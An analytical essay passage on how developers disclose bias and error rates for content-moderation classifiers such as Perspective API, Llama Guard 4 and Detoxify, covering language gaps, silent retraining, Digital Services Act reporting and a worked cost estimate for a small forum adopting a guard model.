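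For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI tested fairness with BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. The larger model was correct on 93% of the questions that lacked the necessary information and 95% of those that included it. A model could score equally well and still flag harmless posts in African-American English, because BBQ doesn't test moderation.

At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model's scores on translated exam questions ranged from 85.3% in Spanish to 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these scores don't directly measure how well the model classifies content, but the gap is still a good reason to test the model on Yoruba posts before using it on them.

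OpenAI reports a moderation accuracy of 46.3% on a test that gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. Accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get the same score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so a user with one policy can't tell what accuracy to expect.

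### What the admissions are worth

A developer's warning about bias can be useful without numbers if it explains the cause. Unitary warns that Detoxify will probably classify a comment with swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", and that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. That warning gives someone who runs a forum for drag performers enough information to rule out the tool.

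Unitary's numbers are less useful. The version of Detoxify it trained to reduce bias scored 0.936 on a measure that combines several AUCs, close to the 0.947 of the winning entry in Jigsaw's public competition. A combined score can hide poor performance on one group. Unitary also included only the nine identities with more than 500 test examples, which left out Asian, Latino and transgender people.

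OpenAI's admission that its synthetic data reduces bias "to some degree" is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes templates that produce hateful examples when the subject is a demographic group, such as "Latino", and safe examples when it is an object, such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 synthetic examples greatly improved an earlier model's detection of hateful content, raising its average precision from 0.417 to 0.551. These pairs should teach a model that hostility toward an object is not hate speech. But because the safe examples are about objects, they can't on their own teach the model that people also mention Latinos harmlessly.

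The choice of comparison can also hide a language gap. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI announced that the new model did better in each of ten languages, including Spanish, Polish and Vietnamese, than the old model had done in English. That's real progress for Polish speakers, but because the new model also improved in English, the comparison doesn't show how well it works for them relative to English speakers.

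Averages can also hide differences between languages. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe content in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content. The averages for French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai were 43% and 3%. On average, speakers of these languages therefore face fewer wrongful flags and more missed harm than English speakers. But a Thai forum needs to know how the model performs in Thai, and the 43% could mean that it performs about equally in all seven languages or that it catches 60% in four and 20% in three.

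### Perspective's open documents and silent retraining

Jigsaw was unusually open about Perspective for a commercial provider. In *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, Jigsaw says it shared its evaluations, training data and benchmarks. Its research paper *A New Generation of Perspective API* covers tests on mixed languages, disguised abuse and bias. As Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw also published Perspective's failure on the sentence "I am a gay man" and then ran a public competition to fix it, which commercial providers rarely do.

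Under the heading "Models contain unintended bias", Perspective's documentation listed words that could raise a score, including "black", "muslim", "feminist" and "gay", and attributed the problem to the models' training data. It recommended that machine-learning researchers who filter their data with Perspective use thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias.

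Users still lacked important information about how the training data was labelled. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, raters could apply the label if either condition held. A blunt but constructive comment could therefore be labelled toxic in the training data without meeting the public definition.

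Hartmann and colleagues also describe the annotation process as undocumented. That is slightly too harsh, since the documentation listed the number of raters per comment, two of the companies that supplied the raters, and sources such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. But it didn't describe the raters themselves, so outsiders can't check whether, for example, few of them understood African-American English. Outsiders also couldn't inspect all the training comments because, according to Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, some contributors did not want their comments made public.

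The documentation also suggested that a site with few moderators hold comments scored 0.9 or higher, and said that nine out of ten people would consider such a comment toxic. That interpretation could be badly wrong on an ordinary site, because Jigsaw had normalised the scores on text that was half toxic.

A published result also applies only to the version that produced it, and Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a change log or version numbers they could select. It announced updates in an online group, but warned that the group might not cover all of them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models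 in a toxicity ranking.

Many of the 10,000 prompts may have been false positives that Jigsaw had fixed, so the drop doesn't show that the new version was worse. Perspective's early bias would also have lasted without retraining. But a site with a fixed threshold might suddenly have flagged far fewer comments without changing anything. Anyone who had measured a gap between groups would also have had to measure it again, without knowing when to do so.

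Outside researchers found faults that Jigsaw's examples of bias didn't cover. *Toxic Bias* reports that, on average, four times as many tweets would face moderation in German as in English translation.

Nobody will be able to run such tests on Perspective after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw plans to end the service. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to study its past behaviour but not test new sentences.

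Forum owners have to find a replacement. The advice on the support site of Discourse, which makes forum software, is to use a general language model. That model may have its own model card, but the card can't include test results for a moderation prompt the forum owner has just written.

### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor. Five are technical:

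- Reproducibility: record the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation, and give each version a name that others can cite.
- Validity: state what the tool measures and where that stops applying.
- Context: accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input, and report when they are missing.
- Uncertainty: make the score reflect how many people agree, not how confident the model is.
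- Languages: test every supported language and report each one separately.

The other five concern governance:

- Independence: keep the tool open-source, free of any vendor, and separate from the systems it evaluates.
- Transparency: let outsiders audit the model, training data and labelling instructions.
- Legitimacy: define toxicity together with the communities it affects, and preserve their disagreements.
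- Accountability: audit continuously, and publish the findings and what changed in response.
- Sustainability: spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving.

The independence requirement addresses a problem that extended beyond moderation. AI developers used Perspective to filter training text for language models, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. If the filter wrongly removed friendly uses of a slur, the model had less chance to learn them, and could then get a better grade from Perspective for avoiding them.

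Hartmann and colleagues believe that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. They object that people track guard models' prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. This objection seems weaker for downloadable models than for Perspective, because a site that runs ShieldGemma can keep the same copy for years and save its own prompt. The site therefore controls whether its results are reproducible.

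Some of the requirements also create privacy risks. Scoring a comment in context means processing more personal data about its author and target, and publishing raters' demographics exposes information about the raters. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge both risks but don't estimate what the infrastructure would cost. They give examples of shared governance that already works, such as Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing.

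They also point out that Perspective's failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about the tool. A closed competitor may be worse without anyone being able to show it. This gives developers a reason to disclose less, and voluntary model cards do little to counter that incentive.

### Error reports under the Digital Services Act

European law requires some disclosure from platforms, but not from the developers who supply them with tools. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year. They must describe any automated moderation, including its purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Small companies are exempt.

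Article 42 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months, and to give accuracy indicators and the number of human moderators for each of the EU's 24 official languages. In principle, a Maltese speaker can therefore learn more about a large platform's errors in Maltese than a Thai speaker can learn about Llama Guard's errors in Thai from its model card.

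The figures are hard to interpret because the law doesn't define accuracy, as Wei, Zufall and Jia objected. Suppose a platform counts an automated removal as an error only if the user complains and wins. The numbers below are invented.

| | French | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Automated removals | 10,000 | 500 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 150 |
| Share of wrongful removals reversed after a complaint | 50% | 10% |
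| Reported error rate | 5% | 3% |
| True error rate | 10% | 30% |

The platform would report that its system works better in Maltese, although its removals of Maltese posts are three times as likely to be wrong. Maltese speakers might complain less because the complaint form is confusing or because nobody who reads their complaints knows Maltese.

Platforms' published reversal rate for decided complaints (39.1%) and Meta's figures for correct removals also don't show which groups the errors affected.

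Even a perfect breakdown by official language would miss most of the disparities that auditors have found. English is one category, so a report would combine African-American English with every other variety. Arabic, Hindi and Turkish have no category, although many people in the EU speak them. The law doesn't require separate figures for posts about gay people or Muslims. Those would be difficult to produce, since a platform would have to classify posts by subject or guess who wrote them. But it could do this on a labelled sample without recording any user's identity.

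### What a small forum can learn from one card

Suppose a volunteer who runs an English-language forum is considering Llama Guard 4. The forum gets 1,000 posts a day, 3% of which break its rules. The volunteer can combine this base rate with the error rates that Meta reports, and the table shows the result. It also shows the result for a forum in another language, using Meta's average for the seven it tested.

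| Posts per day | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 21 | 13 |
| Harmful but missed | 9 | 17 |
| Harmless but flagged | 107 | 29 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 31% |

This is enough to decide that the forum shouldn't let the model delete posts by itself, since about five out of six deletions would be wrong. The volunteer can also estimate that reading the 128 flagged posts, at half a minute each, would take just over an hour a day. In the other language, reading the flagged posts would take about 20 minutes, but the model would miss more than half of the harmful ones.

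The volunteer could not have learned from the card what share of the forum's flags would be correct. Meta's F1 score for English is 61%, which with the 69% recall implies that roughly 55% of the flags in its tests were correct. The share on the forum is much lower, mainly because harmful posts are rarer there than in the tests.

These estimates may still be far off. Meta tested the model on replies from AI chatbots, not on forum posts. It also averaged the results equally across 13 categories, including defamation and false claims about elections. A forum that cares mainly about hate speech won't find separate error rates for it on the card.

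The volunteer also can't use the model card to choose a threshold. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and Meta reports errors only for those outputs. A technically skilled owner could use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score. But the card doesn't show how the errors change as the threshold moves, or whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm, either in general or for posts about any one group.

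The forum would have to collect that information itself. If the volunteer reads every flag for two weeks and notes its score and whether it was correct, they will record about 1,500 wrong flags and 290 right ones. They can then count how many wrong flags a higher threshold would avoid and how much abuse it would let through. To judge a lower threshold, the volunteer also has to read posts that the model did not flag, of which only about one in a hundred would be harmful.

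Differences between groups are harder still. Suppose 5% of the forum's posts mention gay people. A false positive rate of 11% overall could mean 11% for every subject. It could also mean 30% for posts that mention gay people and 10% for the rest, because

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%

The volunteer could discover a gap that large within two weeks. The forum would have about 680 harmless posts mentioning gay people, and the model would flag about 200 of them instead of 75.

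Under-protection would take much longer to detect. Only one or two harmful posts a day would mention gay people, and at Meta's overall rate the model would miss one every two days. To find 20 misses, enough for only a rough estimate, the volunteer would have to read every unflagged post that mentions gay people for about six weeks, or nearly 1,900 posts.

### Who should deal with the remaining errors

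Developers have good reason to leave some decisions to their users, because a developer can't know whether a flag will delete a post or put it in a queue, how many moderators a site has, or whether its members use slurs affectionately. Zeng and colleagues warn that Google's ShieldGemma may be too strict and recommend that users adjust its threshold to their own purposes. A single threshold for everyone would probably suit neither a school nor a forum for drag performers.

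The objection is that disclosure can make users responsible for a developer's fault. The licence for Llama Guard makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using it. Such clauses are common in software, but users of a classifier often can't tell whether it is appropriate. The volunteer in the example didn't choose the training data, can't see it, and probably can't afford to retrain the model.

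Making each site do its own testing is also wasteful. The card for Llama Guard 4 showed 76,428 downloads in a month. If 1% of those downloads led to a site repeating the volunteer's six-week check, people would read about 1.4 million posts to answer a question that Meta could have investigated once.

Warnings also work only if people follow them. Jigsaw published threshold guidance, yet Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often converted Perspective's scores into binary labels at ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting the choice. Some also used the toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility, which are different from toxicity. In one set of tweets from members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 for incivility. Better documentation would not have prevented all of these problems, since users already had some of the information they needed.

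York and McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, put most of the responsibility for addressing bias on the companies that moderate. They recommend that these companies regularly audit their systems for bias, audit any outside vendors, and let users appeal to a person and explain the context. That is reasonable for a large platform, which can refuse to buy a tool until the vendor supplies figures on its bias. A volunteer moderator lacks that bargaining power but can still offer appeals, and someone who knows the forum may handle them better than a distant contractor.

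The argument from context is convincing for thresholds but much less so for missing error rates. Meta doesn't need to know anything about a particular forum to measure how often Llama Guard flags harmless posts about gay people at several thresholds, or how much abuse in Thai it misses. Meta would have to pay for labelled posts, and the results would go out of date and wouldn't transfer exactly to every site. But the volunteer could start from the results, pick a threshold that suits the forum, and spend a few evenings checking whether the published gap appears there too.
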